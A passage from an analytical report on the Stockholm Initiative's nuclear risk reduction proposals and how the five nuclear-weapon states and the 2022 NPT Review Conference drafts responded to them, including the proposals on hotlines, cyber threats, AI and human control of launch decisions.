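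The hotlines in paragraph 8(d)(ii) are the package's most concrete proposal related to technology. A hotline can help with almost any failure in the chain of command, because a leader who receives an alarming report can ask the other side about it before acting. The group wanted hotlines built on "robust and trusted" technology, presumably because a channel that an intruder could fake or cut would do more harm than good in a crisis. The group did not explain what it meant by joint data centres, but the term probably refers to places where rivals would share information about missile launches, so that each could check its own warning against the other's data. Both measures require governments that distrust each other to cooperate before a crisis.

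Paragraph 8(d)(iv) deals with weapons that can mislead the people and software assessing a warning. An observer cannot tell whether a dual-capable missile in flight carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. Counterspace weapons can jam, blind or destroy satellites, including those that watch for launches. The Berlin ministers had wanted states to reverse this problem, known as entanglement. The paragraph asks the five only to work on the "impacts on nuclear risk" of such systems, which makes it the weakest of the requests addressed to them.

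AI received little attention when the group presented its proposals in New York. Linde gave hotlines as the example of what needed doing and spoke only of "several technological developments" that might be destabilising. The Swiss president, Ignazio Cassis, called for measures against accidents and misunderstandings, and his government's announcement also gave hotlines as the example. Belgium, Finland and Switzerland recommended the group's proposals on risk in the disarmament committee on 4 August. The official record of that three-hour meeting does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", though Switzerland also wanted talks among the nuclear-weapon states to cover cyberspace, outer space and hypersonic weapons.

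### A standing place on the agenda

The proposals in paragraph 11 for follow-up work are firmer than the technology clauses. The conference "should decide" to make strategic and nuclear risk reduction a standing item throughout the next review cycle. The Preparatory Committee divides its debates into clusters, the first of which covers disarmament, and can reserve time within a cluster for a "specific issue". Risk reduction would become one of these issues, so delegations would discuss it at each session without having to argue for its place on the agenda.

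Co-facilitators from nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states could then organise discussions between the annual sessions and collect news of relevant developments. They would report to each meeting of the Preparatory Committee and then to the next Review Conference, which the group expected in 2025. That conference would take stock and consider further steps. The 2022 conference would also call on all parties, and the five nuclear-weapon states in particular, to cover risk reduction in their national reports on implementing the treaty.

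A standing item would have been useful for technology, which changes faster than the NPT's main documents. Delegates could have raised a new system or incident within a year. The 2010 action plan was still the latest agreed text in 2022, and its Action 5, which deals with accidental use, does not mention cyber attacks or AI. A facilitator from one of the five nuclear-weapon states would also have been in an awkward position if that country had nothing to report.

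But the group did not specify the reports' content or format, or propose any questions about cyber security or AI. The five could therefore have answered in generalities, and states would have had trouble comparing the reports. The scheme also depended on the parties agreeing a final document at the conference, because without one there would be no decision to carry out.

The group's other idea for the process was a United Nations body to identify and develop effective measures. This could be a group of governmental experts, which is a small panel with members from selected countries, or an open-ended working group, which every UN member can join. Either could in principle include the nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, although the group did not make this argument. It raised the idea very tentatively, writing that the conference "could encourage consideration of" such a body.

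Linde put the request more bluntly, telling the conference that the group expected all nuclear-weapon states to commit to a process on both disarmament and risk reduction. Switzerland likewise asked the committee for practical measures and a follow-up process. These governments seem to have valued the continuing discussion at least as much as any single measure in the package.

### Does risk reduction put off disarmament?

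Critics of risk reduction fear that if nuclear weapons come to seem manageable, governments will feel less pressure to get rid of them. A nuclear-weapon state could set up a hotline, discuss AI with its rivals and present both to the NPT as progress. This would make the world somewhat safer, but the state would still have all its warheads, and critics fear that this could go on for decades.

Several delegations made versions of this argument on 4 August. Egypt, speaking for the New Agenda Coalition, supported urgent proposals to reduce risk but thought that without a direct link to a world free of nuclear weapons, such measures would at best sustain "the illusion that humans could live with nuclear weapons indefinitely". Mexico was open to including them in the final document as long as nobody treated them as a substitute for disarmament. Ireland wanted benchmarks and argued that a state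 that enlarges and modernises its arsenal is not meaningfully reducing risk.

South Africa's objection came closest to addressing the package itself. Its delegate did not want non-nuclear-weapon states burdened with confidence-building measures "to improve predictability in international relations". The package asks all parties to take part in measures that can "improve predictability in international relations". South Africa also wanted more from the five nuclear-weapon states than political signals and dialogue among themselves, which make up much of the package. The summary record does not show South Africa naming the paper, so the connection is inferred from the close similarity in wording.

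Six days later, Austria and 16 other states, including Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and Peru, issued the revised version of a competing working paper, *Measures to reduce the breadth of risks associated with nuclear weapons* (2022, NPT/CONF.2020/WP.60/Rev.1). They regarded new weapons, modernised arsenals and nuclear threats as adding to the risk, so they wanted states to stop increasing it as well as manage the existing risk.

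Most of the measures came from a list compiled in 2016 by a UN working group open to all members. The first measures are cuts to deployed strategic weapons and other kinds of nuclear weapons, and a rapid reduction of the global stockpile. States would also give up plans to launch on warning and, as an interim step, promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Every state with nuclear weapons would regularly tell the UN Secretary-General how many it had, where they were and how ready they were for use, and the Secretary-General would publish this information. Countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons would report any on their own soil. That request was uncomfortable for some supporters of the Swiss-led package, which contained no comparable request.

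Governments that support the ban treaty see risk reduction and disarmament as largely the same activity. The European Leadership Network's *Nuclear deterrence perpetuates nuclear risks*, which explains their view, calls eliminating nuclear weapons the "gold-standard" of risk reduction. Short of that, these governments want the weapons kept as far as possible from any use or accident, for example by taking them off alert.

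The Austrian paper is also firmer on command systems. Its sponsors said the vulnerability of command and control and early-warning networks to cyber attack was adding to the danger, and wanted nuclear-armed states to "ensure the protection" of command and control from cyber threats. They asked states to avoid military installations that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They said automation had already increased the potential for error and rapid escalation, but they proposed no measure against it, did not mention AI by name, and did not ask for human control of launch decisions. In August 2022, neither group of states had a proposal for limiting the role of machines.

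The critics' objection applies strongly to protecting command systems from hackers. This protection makes an accidental war less likely, but it also makes a nuclear arsenal more dependable and therefore more useful to its owner. The Austrian group responded by declaring that support for such measures does not imply support for possessing or using nuclear weapons. The declaration protects the sponsors' principles, but nuclear-armed states can still benefit militarily from the measures.

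The Stockholm Initiative replied that risk reduction "is part of nuclear disarmament and can further advance it". It relied on Action 5 of the 2010 plan, which the package reprints in full. In it, the five nuclear-weapon states committed to faster progress on the steps leading to disarmament, including an overall reduction in stockpiles and a lower risk of accidental use. This list, which all the parties had agreed to, supports the group's view that risk reduction and disarmament belong together. It gives the five no basis for claiming that measures against accidents were a separate, easier programme.

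The package reaffirms the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons and encourages the five nuclear-weapon states to honour their earlier commitments, but otherwise asks for no cuts in weapons. The group requested cuts in its other working paper, the stepping stones, so a state could still carry out one part of the programme and neglect the rest. The package also never states outright that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, although Finland and Sweden both told the committee so. The package calls elimination the "best way" to end nuclear risk, whereas the Austrian group called it the only way. These small differences mattered to governments that had seen earlier commitments go unfulfilled.

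The critics' claim that the package delays disarmament is hard to support. South Africa itself told the committee that there had been no progress on the NPT's disarmament article in fifty years. If so, disarmament had stalled long before risk reduction became a popular subject, and the package can hardly be the cause. The critics' suspicion is easier to support, because the package could give the five something to point to while the stalemate continued. The five's own papers on risk reduction, which came out between the two versions of the package, gave the critics some reason to expect this.

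In a commentary for the European Leadership Network after the conference, Vieluf criticized both sides of the argument. She wrote that states do misuse risk reduction to make deterrence more credible, and that their actions do not match their assurances that it will not replace disarmament. But serious risk reduction also requires concessions from them, because deterrence often relies on leaving an opponent unsure when a state would use its weapons, and many risk reduction measures are meant to remove that uncertainty. She concluded that NPT members could and should make immediate progress on risk reduction. Pelopidas and Egeland (2024), in *The false promise of nuclear risk reduction*, were less hopeful, and traced its appeal to the belief that more fundamental policy changes are undesirable or out of reach.

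Some governments evidently saw no need to choose between the Austrian paper and the package. Kazakhstan and Thailand sponsored the paper and supported the package. At least four other sponsors of the paper (Liechtenstein, Malta, Mexico and Peru) later joined a statement, read out by Switzerland, that called risk reduction an essential complement to disarmament and not a substitute for it. The United Kingdom also joined it.

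In 2025 France, the United Kingdom, the United States and 14 other states agreed on stronger wording in *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025), a paper for the Preparatory Committee. It describes risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". The words "nor a prerequisite" address a separate concern, that nuclear-weapon states might refuse to disarm until the world had become safer. Although three of the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted this wording, the policy remained unsettled, and at the 2026 conference Austria was still urging all five to deliver credible risk reduction and to shrink their arsenals.

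## How the nuclear-weapon states responded, 2020 to 2022

The Stockholm Initiative addressed most of its proposals to the five nuclear-weapon states. By the end of July 2022, Britain, France and the United States had acknowledged the group in writing, but China and Russia apparently had not. All five published a joint paper on risk in December 2021 and a joint statement against nuclear war the following month. Both texts contain things the group had asked for, though others had asked for them too.

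### What each government said about the group

Britain gave the clearest answer. BASIC noted in June 2019 that British diplomats had welcomed the initiative in principle when it began. In November 2021 the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office told Parliament in a written answer, *Nuclear Weapons* (2021), that Britain supported the initiative and valued Sweden's leadership but did not agree with every recommendation. A month later a defence minister, Jeremy Quin, repeated this almost word for word in another answer, also titled *Nuclear Weapons* (2021), after first saying that the British deterrent would remain essential for as long as global security demanded it. Neither answer specified which recommendations Britain disagreed with.

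British policy had meanwhile moved away from what the group wanted. In March 2021 the government raised the ceiling on its warhead stockpile to 260, after earlier aiming for 180 by the mid-2020s, and said it would no longer publish figures for its operational stockpile or deployed warheads and missiles. Ann Linde, the Swedish foreign minister, told Arms Control Today that this was a clear step in the wrong direction, and said the same to the British foreign secretary, Dominic Raab. The government became less transparent even though its support for the initiative was probably sincere.

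Linde also raised the initiative with the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, days after he took office in early 2021. She and the Canadian and German foreign ministers then wrote to the new administration on the group's behalf, asking it to consider the 22 stepping stones seriously. When Arms Control Today asked how the administration had responded, Linde described the letter and said she hoped for further conversations, but did not report a reply.

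France does not seem to have published its own reaction. The only known French or American text from these years that names the group is a paper the two countries submitted with Britain in July 2022. In it, the three countries use the polite, noncommittal phrase "note with interest" about proposals from three sources: the Stockholm Initiative, another group of non-nuclear-weapon states called the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, and the American project Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament.

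Neither Russia nor China is known to have replied directly to the Initiative in this period, though an official may well have done so in a closed meeting or an obscure speech. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, wrote in December 2021 that dialogue on strategic stability remained high on the agenda between Moscow and Washington. If Russia saw nuclear risk mainly as a matter for itself and the United States, it had little reason to reply to the Initiative's sixteen member states.

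China preferred to submit its own proposals. Reaching Critical Will's list of conference papers includes five from China alone, on disarmament, non-proliferation, the Middle East, peaceful uses and security assurances. At a Geneva event in July 2024, China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, listed the Stockholm Initiative among several groups and countries with views on nuclear risk, but did not endorse any of its proposals (*Remarks by Ambassador SHEN Jian at the Side Event "Nuclear Risk Reduction"*, 2024).

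The Government Offices of Sweden invite all NPT parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to support the group's proposals. None of the five is among the 31 supporters of the risk reduction package.

### Resistance on doctrine

BASIC has provided the best evidence of what the five disliked. Paul and Ingram report that the request to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in doctrine "attracted the biggest push-back" when the group consulted nuclear-weapon states before the Review Conference. They do not identify the states or repeat their arguments, so their account does not show whether all five objected equally. Still, both knew many of the officials involved, and BASIC had no obvious reason to exaggerate resistance to a project it supported.

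The resistance is understandable, because a hotline leaves a state's nuclear plans as they were, whereas a smaller role for nuclear weapons means giving up some threat the state now makes, such as the threat to use them first in a losing conventional war. But the five had accepted a smaller role in principle in 2010, when they agreed to engage with a view to diminishing it, and their representatives later told BASIC's roundtables that the 2010 action plan was still relevant.

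China's declared policy went further than the stepping stones. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Diminishing the Roles and Significance of Nuclear Weapons*, China was the only one of the five with a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and it wanted the other four to make the same unconditional commitment. The United States doubted that China's pledge was as unconditional as stated, and China rejected those doubts.

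American policy seemed open to change for a while. As a candidate in 2020, Joe Biden had favoured either no first use or a declaration that the sole purpose of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack. Paul and Ingram recall that hopes for such a declaration had faded by the time the conference met, and cite a *Financial Times* report of October 2021 that allies were lobbying Biden against no first use. At least one member of the Stockholm Initiative, the Netherlands, shared the allies' doubts. Its government did not think that a no-first-use policy would contribute to strategic stability under the conditions of the time. Because its members disagreed about doctrine, the Initiative is unlikely to have put strong pressure on the nuclear-weapon states to change theirs.

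The clauses on cyber threats and AI do not seem to have provoked any comparable resistance, probably because they asked for so little.

### The five states' joint paper

On 7 December 2021, seven months after the package, the five nuclear-weapon states published *Strategic risk reduction*, a four-page working paper for the Review Conference (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.33). It was the closest they came to a collective reply, although it does not mention the Stockholm Initiative.

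The five wanted to reduce the danger that one of them would use nuclear weapons because of misperception, miscommunication or miscalculation. To do so, they would build confidence through regular dialogue, explain their doctrines and military activities more clearly, and maintain tools for preventing or managing a crisis. These tools should increase the time available for decisions, which was also a request in the Berlin stepping stones.

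Most of the measures that follow already existed. They include hotlines between pairs of states, advance notice of missile launches, bilateral talks, a shared glossary of nuclear terms, and "de-targeting", which means not aiming nuclear weapons at any country's territory. De-targeting makes an accidental launch less harmful. In *Getting P5 strategic risk reduction right*, Meier and Hoell (2020), two specialists at European think tanks, had suggested both de-targeting and taking weapons off high alert. The five states did not mention alert levels in their paper.

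The five nuclear-weapon states also committed to having a working group of military and diplomatic experts continue to exchange views on doctrine and strategic risk after the Review Conference. The experts would share good practices and "explore opportunities for practical measures", but the five did not say when they would report or what measures they had in mind.

The paper does not mention AI, automation, cyber threats or new technology in general. Its closest reference is a remark that states may misunderstand each other's "military capability developments". That remark is about misunderstanding a rival's new weapons, not about software failing in a state's own warning system. The five states gave no reason for the omission. Each had to approve every sentence, so they may have dropped subjects on which even a general statement would have taken too long to agree. They may also have been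 reluctant to discuss weaknesses in their command systems with the governments most likely to exploit them.

The paper differs from the package in more than its silence on technology.

| Subject | Stockholm Initiative's package | The five states' paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lower the risk of nuclear use until the weapons are gone, as part of disarmament | Lower the risk of nuclear use and of armed conflict involving nuclear-armed states |
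| AI and cyber threats | Work on steps against new risks | Not mentioned |
| Doctrine | Reduce the role of nuclear weapons and lower alert levels | Explain existing doctrines and discuss them |
| Crisis communication | Set up and improve hotlines and joint data centres | Keep existing channels and pursue new opportunities |
| Other governments | Include them in the five states' dialogue | Welcome their contributions and stay open to dialogue |
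| Follow-up | A standing item in NPT reviews, with regular reports | A working group of the five, with no promise to report |

The word "strategic" in the title also matters because, as Hoell (2022) explains in *Working paper on strategic risk reduction*, NPT parties disagreed about whether to focus on "nuclear" or "strategic" risk. Governments that speak of nuclear risk usually mean the dangers of the weapons and of the plans for using them, while strategic risk includes any conflict between nuclear powers that might escalate. The wider definition is reasonable, because a conventional war is one of the likelier ways for a nuclear war to begin, but it also spreads the responsibility for reducing risk. The five nuclear-weapon states wrote that they should not be the only contributors to risk reduction, and that building a more secure environment was everyone's task.

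They also treated deterrence as worth preserving. In their view, the safety and security of nuclear weapons complement risk reduction but are also "essential to sustaining a credible and effective deterrent". The group's critics had feared that governments would use risk reduction to preserve deterrence.

Non-nuclear-weapon states gained less access to the five nuclear-weapon states than some had wanted. Meier and Hoell had proposed standardised progress reports and regular meetings between the five and groups such as the Stockholm Initiative, followed by public briefings. The five were regularly briefing the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative at the time, but these briefings fell short of a proper exchange on particular issues. In the joint paper the five offered "continued openness to dialogue", which did not oblige them to do more.

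#### Did the package lead to the working group?

The package had encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to work on nuclear risk "for instance in a working group", and seven months later they announced one. The timing makes it plausible that the package influenced them, but the five traced their commitment to P5 conferences in London in 2020, before the package, and Paris in 2021. They had promised even earlier to discuss doctrine, and BASIC welcomed that promise in June 2019, in the week of the Stockholm Initiative's first meeting.

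The origin of the group's work on strategic risk is harder to trace. The Berlin ministers had asked for a "structured dialogue" on nuclear risk in February 2020. From June 2020 the European Leadership Network and the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French think tank, explored the idea of a working group on strategic risk with officials and experts from all five countries. Hoell, who wrote up the project, noted with satisfaction that the five had adopted this recommendation. Compared with the ministers' request, the wording of their paper is closer to the think tanks' proposal, since both refer to "strategic" risk. American officials also had their own forum for the subject, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. Arms Control Today reported that by 2019 one of the forum's working groups had identified interim measures to reduce nuclear risk as a topic.

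The Stockholm Initiative may have had some indirect influence, because Hoell's list of recommended measures cites the package's clause on hotlines and the risk of miscalculation. But the five nuclear-weapon states did not promise a new hotline in their paper.

The five states list "political statements promoting restraint and reassurance", and the group's revised package refers to "political statements promoting restraint". This similarity alone is not evidence that the five copied the group, because the revision dates from August 2022, eight months after the five states' paper.

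The Stockholm Initiative responded coolly to the five states' work. Its ministers met a week after the paper's date and "took note" of the Paris meeting's outcome, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval, and encouraged the five to produce more concrete results (Stockholm Initiative, 2021).

The five nuclear-weapon states kept talking. The British national report for the 2026 conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes exchanges under Britain's chairmanship on doctrines, perceptions of strategic risk and practical steps that could reduce that risk. The subjects were nearly the same as in 2021.

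### The leaders' statement of January 2022

On 3 January 2022, a day before the Review Conference had been due to open, the leaders of the five nuclear-weapon states issued a joint statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races. For the first time, all five jointly affirmed what Reagan and Gorbachev had said in 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised to maintain and strengthen national measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI or cyber threats.

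The Stockholm Initiative had in substance asked for this statement, suggesting in its package that the Review Conference use the 1985 sentence as the basis for a commitment that nuclear weapons are never used again. In one respect the group got more than it had asked for, because the leaders who could order a nuclear attack made the statement themselves, without waiting for a conference to adopt it. But "never used again" is a stricter standard than "must never be fought". A government could accept the 1985 sentence and still plan to fire a single nuclear weapon as a warning, on the theory that this would prevent a nuclear war. The statement did not require any of the five to change its doctrine.

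The Stockholm Initiative (2022) welcomed the statement a month later without taking credit for it, asked for concrete measures, and repeated that nuclear weapons must never be used again. In December 2021, the ministers had come a little closer to claiming credit. They said that the extension of New START and an earlier statement by Biden and Vladimir Putin, which contained the 1985 sentence, "respond to" two of the stepping stones. This could mean only that the events matched the group's proposals, and there is no public evidence that either president acted because of the group.

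The January statement has several other explanations. Three of the five leaders had already endorsed the sentence in June 2021, Biden and Putin at their Geneva summit, and Putin and Xi Jinping when they extended their countries' treaty of friendship. Britain and France, both American allies, then only had to accept wording that their rivals had accepted. The European Leadership Network and its French partner had also discussed a declaration against nuclear war with officials from the five, and Hoell counted the January statement among the recommendations the five had adopted. A Review Conference was about to open, so all five had an interest in showing that they took their obligations seriously, and endorsing the sentence required little of them.

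Some of the lobbying came from within the group. The Dutch government said that it had urged the five, bilaterally and in multilateral settings, to embrace the 1985 sentence. BASIC had seen a chance to update it as early as June 2019. Members and friends of the Stockholm Initiative therefore appear to have helped keep the idea under discussion, but the two bilateral statements of June 2021 probably mattered more.

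Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, seven weeks after the joint statement, and Russian leaders made remarks that many governments understood as nuclear threats. Russian officials denied intending them as threats. Paul and Ingram considered the statement a turning point and a real step towards disarmament, but by March 2023 they found that people increasingly saw it as a "meaningless 'bumper sticker'".

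### Human control in the three-power paper

On 29 July 2022, three days before the postponed conference opened, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (NPT/CONF.2020/WP.70). They presented it as a list of ways they were carrying out the January statement.

The paper overlaps with the group's agenda at several points. The three states said they maintained procedures to give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis, and were ready to work towards more secure communication channels among the five capitals, which they called a "modest step". They promised to be open about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets. They also stated that work on strategic risk "does not replace disarmament obligations", a point never made explicitly in the package.

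The most important passage for AI is a commitment to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers the sensors and assessments used to judge whether an attack is under way, and "executing" covers the orders and the crews who carry them out. A commitment that covered only the decision itself would allow one machine to produce the warning and another to carry out the order, with a president deciding solely on the basis of the first machine's output.

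The commitment's main weakness is that the three states did not say which actions they considered "critical" or who would judge. For example, a program might merge data from hundreds of sensors and discard what it classifies as noise before an officer sees anything. This filtering could determine whether the officer sees an attack at all, but a government could call it routine processing and treat only the officer's later review as critical. "Involvement" is also vague, since it includes approving a machine's recommendation in ten seconds. Other states could not check any of this because the relevant software and procedures are secret.

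The paper mentions neither AI nor cyber threats. Leaving out AI does little harm, because the commitment covers every kind of automation and will not become outdated when the technology changes. Leaving out cyber threats is more serious, because an intruder who alters the data can mislead people even when they control every step.

The Stockholm Initiative's claim to influence is weakest on human control, which it had not yet asked for. The three governments described their commitment as "consistent with long-standing policy", so their NPT paper apparently recorded what they regarded as existing practice. Interest in nuclear risk among non-nuclear-weapon states, including the group, may have encouraged them to do so. They wrote that existing initiatives were making welcome contributions to risk reduction, and offered to work with others on measures that the conference could endorse. But the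 wording on human control was their own, and it was firmer and more specific than anything the group had proposed on AI.

China and Russia were not party to the paper. Russia could not have signed it without condemning its own actions, since the opening paragraph denounces its "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression" and "reckless nuclear actions". The three signatories also rejected nuclear rhetoric meant for coercion or blackmail, while maintaining that nuclear weapons should serve to deter aggression and prevent war. Paul and Ingram mention this distinction between coercion and deterrence in arguing against the belief that the war had made nuclear weapons more valuable. A government that opposes all nuclear threats would see little difference between responsible and irresponsible ones.

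China published no explanation for its absence, and there is no sign that the three invited it to join. It would have had several reasons to refuse. The paper criticises Russia, with which China had just extended a friendship treaty. It also calls on "all relevant states" to stop producing fissile material for weapons, which China, unlike the other four, had not announced it would do. The promise of transparency about budgets and modernisation plans would have been awkward for China, which says little about either. China might also have objected to the statement that states should consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", because this does not rule out first use.

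China's later approach to nuclear risk was also more political than technical. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Working Paper on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) starts from common security and the rejection of a "cold-war mentality". This position is compatible with human control, and in November 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China therefore probably stayed out of the 2022 paper because of its other contents.

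## What reached the 2022 Review Conference's draft final document

When the postponed Review Conference met in New York from 1 to 26 August 2022, delegates had more than seventy working papers, including the Stockholm Initiative's package and the three-power paper. The last draft of the final document repeats two of the Initiative's clauses almost word for word. It also contains a promise of talks on emerging technologies, but no mention of AI or of cyber threats to nuclear weapons. Russia refused to accept the document because of its passages on Ukraine, so the conference did not adopt it.

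### Judging whether wording carried over

NPT drafts do not cite sources, so evidence of borrowing is mostly in the wording. Identical phrases are the best evidence, particularly when they are long and unusual. A shared measure described in different words is weaker evidence, because several governments may have proposed it. A shared theme, such as worry about new technology, is almost no evidence.

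Both the package and the last draft refer to the "role and significance of nuclear weapons" in military doctrines, but this does not necessarily mean that the draft borrowed from the package, because the phrase comes from Action 5 of the 2010 action plan. Much NPT language is shared in this way. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, for example, also relied on Action 5 in its recommendations to the conference.

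The group's revised package is dated 12 August, the same date as the first disarmament drafts, so a phrase that appears only in the revision could have come from the drafts. This affects very little of the package, because it had hardly changed since 2021.

### The last draft

The conference's president, Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina, issued the last draft, NPT/CONF.2020/CRP.1/Rev.2, on the evening of 25 August. It is recorded as the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022), numbered WP.77. Its first 186 paragraphs review how the treaty has worked, and paragraph 187 lists 102 measures for the future.

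Measure 39 is the clearest case of borrowing. In it, all parties commit to confidence-building measures that "can, directly or indirectly, improve predictability in international relations". Nearly thirty consecutive words are the same as in the package. The match is too long to be a coincidence, so the package is the most likely source, unless both texts copied an older one. The measure's other clause, on dialogue to ease tensions, also follows the package but omits the words "creating an environment", possibly because they recall the American project Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament.

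However, measure 39 has nothing to do with technology and puts no special duty on the nuclear-weapon states. It also contains the language about predictability that South Africa seems to have objected to earlier that month.

The draft's clause on technology is measure 37(a). In it, the five nuclear-weapon states commit "to intensify regular dialogue" among themselves and with non-nuclear-weapon states on doctrines, arsenals, the causes of international tension and "the potential implications of emerging technologies".

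The words "implications of emerging technologies" also appear in the package's clause on research, but the phrase is too common to prove that the draft borrowed it. The more demanding part of the package had asked the five nuclear-weapon states to work on steps to make new risks from cyber capabilities, AI and machine learning less likely. Under the draft, they would only discuss the implications of technologies they chose themselves.

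The draft is firmer than the package in one respect. The group had only wanted the conference to "encourage" the five nuclear-weapon states, whereas in the draft they "commit". The group may therefore have worded its proposal more cautiously than it needed to. In exchange, however, the five states' commitments on risk apply "without prejudice to national security", which would let any of them decline to discuss the software in its warning systems.

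| Subject | Stockholm Initiative's proposals | Last draft, August 2022 | Evidence of carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging technology | Work on steps against new risks | Dialogue on potential implications | Shared theme, with a weaker measure |
| AI | Named in the package | Not mentioned | None |
| Cyber threats | Minimise vulnerabilities, for example in command and control | Only the cybersecurity of nuclear materials and facilities | None for nuclear weapons |
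| Hotlines | Robust and trusted crisis communication | "Crisis-proof communication lines" | Same measure |
| Decision time | Measures to extend it | Policies and procedures to increase it | Same measure, also in the five states' paper |
| Doctrine | Reduce the role of nuclear weapons | Diminish that role, with a view to eliminating it | Shared wording from 2010 |
| Reporting | Cover risk reduction in national reports | Two reports per cycle, covering risk reduction | Same measure |
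| Standing agenda item | Risk reduction as a specific issue, with co-facilitators | Time for a structured discussion of disarmament commitments | Same measure in part |
| UN body | Consider an expert group or open-ended working group | Not mentioned | None |
| Measures by all parties | Confidence-building and dialogue | Nearly the same text | Identical phrases |

The measures on decision time are at least as close to the five states' joint paper of December 2021 as to the group's proposals. Under measure 37(c), the five would maintain their practice of not targeting any state, and "continue to maintain and develop" procedures that give leaders more time. The joint paper had already covered both points, and the word "continue" suggests that the drafters were recording what the five said they already did.

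The draft came closer to the package on follow-up. The five nuclear-weapon states would report twice in each review cycle on their arsenals, doctrines and risk reduction measures, and the Preparatory Committee would set aside time for a structured discussion of how states were meeting their disarmament commitments, including those on risk. This would have met much of the group's request for regular scrutiny, but the draft did not give risk reduction its own place on the agenda or provide for co-facilitators to continue work between sessions. It is also uncertain how much the group influenced the reporting provision, because the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative had also asked for two reports per cycle.

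The draft does not mention human control, although three of the five nuclear-weapon states had committed themselves to it on 29 July. The Stockholm Initiative had not asked the conference to take up their wording.

### One reference in 27?

In a report for King's College London, Williams counted 27 references to "technology" in the draft and found that only one dealt with the effect of emerging technologies on nuclear risk or disarmament. That count is too low for WP.77, the text the report cites, which uses "technology" more than thirty times, or more than fifty if "technologies" and "technological" are included. Most of these references concern civilian nuclear energy, medicine or trade. Williams's main point still holds, because measure 37(a) is the only clause about what emerging technologies could mean for nuclear risk.

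In the report, Williams quotes a commitment by the nuclear-weapon states to "better understand and minimize vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", and to refrain from related actions that could increase nuclear risk. WP.77 contains no such clause. The wording may come from an earlier draft, most likely one by Subsidiary Body 1, which negotiated future disarmament measures.

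If so, the group's cyber proposal got further than the last draft suggests. The Berlin stepping stones had called for minimising "vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies and cyber threats". The two passages share the verb, the object and both sources of danger, so a connection is plausible. Negotiators would also have replaced a promise to act, and to refrain from harmful acts, with a promise to talk.

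### What changed during August

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists the successive drafts. Main Committee I, which reviewed past progress on disarmament, and Subsidiary Body 1 issued separate drafts on 12 August and a merged one on 19 August. Zlauvinen issued his first draft of the whole final document on 22 August and two revisions on 25 August.

The earliest text on doctrine went further than anything the Stockholm Initiative had adopted. Salisbury CND's *No-First-Use and the NPT Review Conference* (2022) quotes a clause from Subsidiary Body 1's draft of 12 August under which the nuclear-weapon states "and their allies" would reduce and eliminate the role of nuclear weapons in their doctrines. Under the clause, this should include a policy of no first use or sole purpose for the nuclear-weapon states. Sweden had raised both policies in 2019. The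 last draft mentions neither and no longer refers to allies.

The same early draft would have committed the five never to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty "under any circumstances", according to ICAN's *First drafts of NPT Review Conference outcome documents are released* (2022). The last draft limits this promise to what each state's existing national statement allows, so the exceptions that the stepping stones approach was meant to narrow would have remained.

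Two changes directly affected wording from the package. The committee's draft of 16 August (NPT Review Conference, 2022) repeats the package's statement that full implementation of the treaty, including disarmament, "remains the best way to eliminate nuclear risks". The last draft instead adopted the view of the group's critics, Austria and its co-sponsors, that eliminating nuclear weapons is "the only way" to do so.

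The draft of 16 August also welcomed the five leaders' affirmation that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, which the package was meant to build on. The last draft only notes the leaders' statement and does not repeat the affirmation. Russia's conduct since January may have made other governments reluctant to welcome the statement, but the drafts do not explain the change.

It is usually impossible to tell who asked for a change. Acheson (2022) reported in *Disarmament Needs Determined Action*, an editorial for the monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, that the subsidiary bodies met without outside observers and that most nuclear-armed states sent their "corrections" to the committee's chair in writing. The exception is a paragraph that recognised the importance of reports by members of nuclear alliances on reducing the role of nuclear weapons. States under nuclear protection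 openly demanded its deletion. Germany, a founding member of the Stockholm Initiative, argued that the paragraph would create a third category of state, contrary to the treaty. It was still in the draft of 16 August but not in the last one.

Members of the Initiative also held important positions in the negotiations. *10th NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova, 2022) describes how Zlauvinen, the conference's Argentine president, invited a small group of states to negotiate the disarmament and non-proliferation sections in parallel once it was clear that the main committees would not agree. The group, which included Indonesia, met at Finland's mission under the Finnish ambassador, Jarmo Viinanen. Argentina, Finland and Indonesia were all founding members of the Initiative. This gave the Initiative good access to the drafting, but a president or chair is supposed to find common ground, and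 there is no public evidence that any of them used the position to promote the package.

### Russia's refusal

A dispute over Ukrainian nuclear sites ended the negotiations. In paragraph 34 of the last draft, the conference would have expressed "grave concern" about military activities near the Zaporizhzhia power plant and about Ukraine's loss of control over it. In another passage, it would have stressed the "paramount importance" of control by Ukraine's authorities. Neither passage named Russia. An earlier version had called on Russia directly to return the facilities, but the drafters removed this in the final days.

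Other delegations thought they had a deal on the morning of 26 August. That afternoon Russia gave Zlauvinen amendments, too late to negotiate. At the closing meeting, according to the conference's record, the Russian delegate objected to five "political" paragraphs and said Russia had wanted to modify them, not delete them. This is hard to reconcile with Mukhatzhanova's account, in which Russia had asked throughout the conference for the removal of any text on Ukraine's nuclear facilities.

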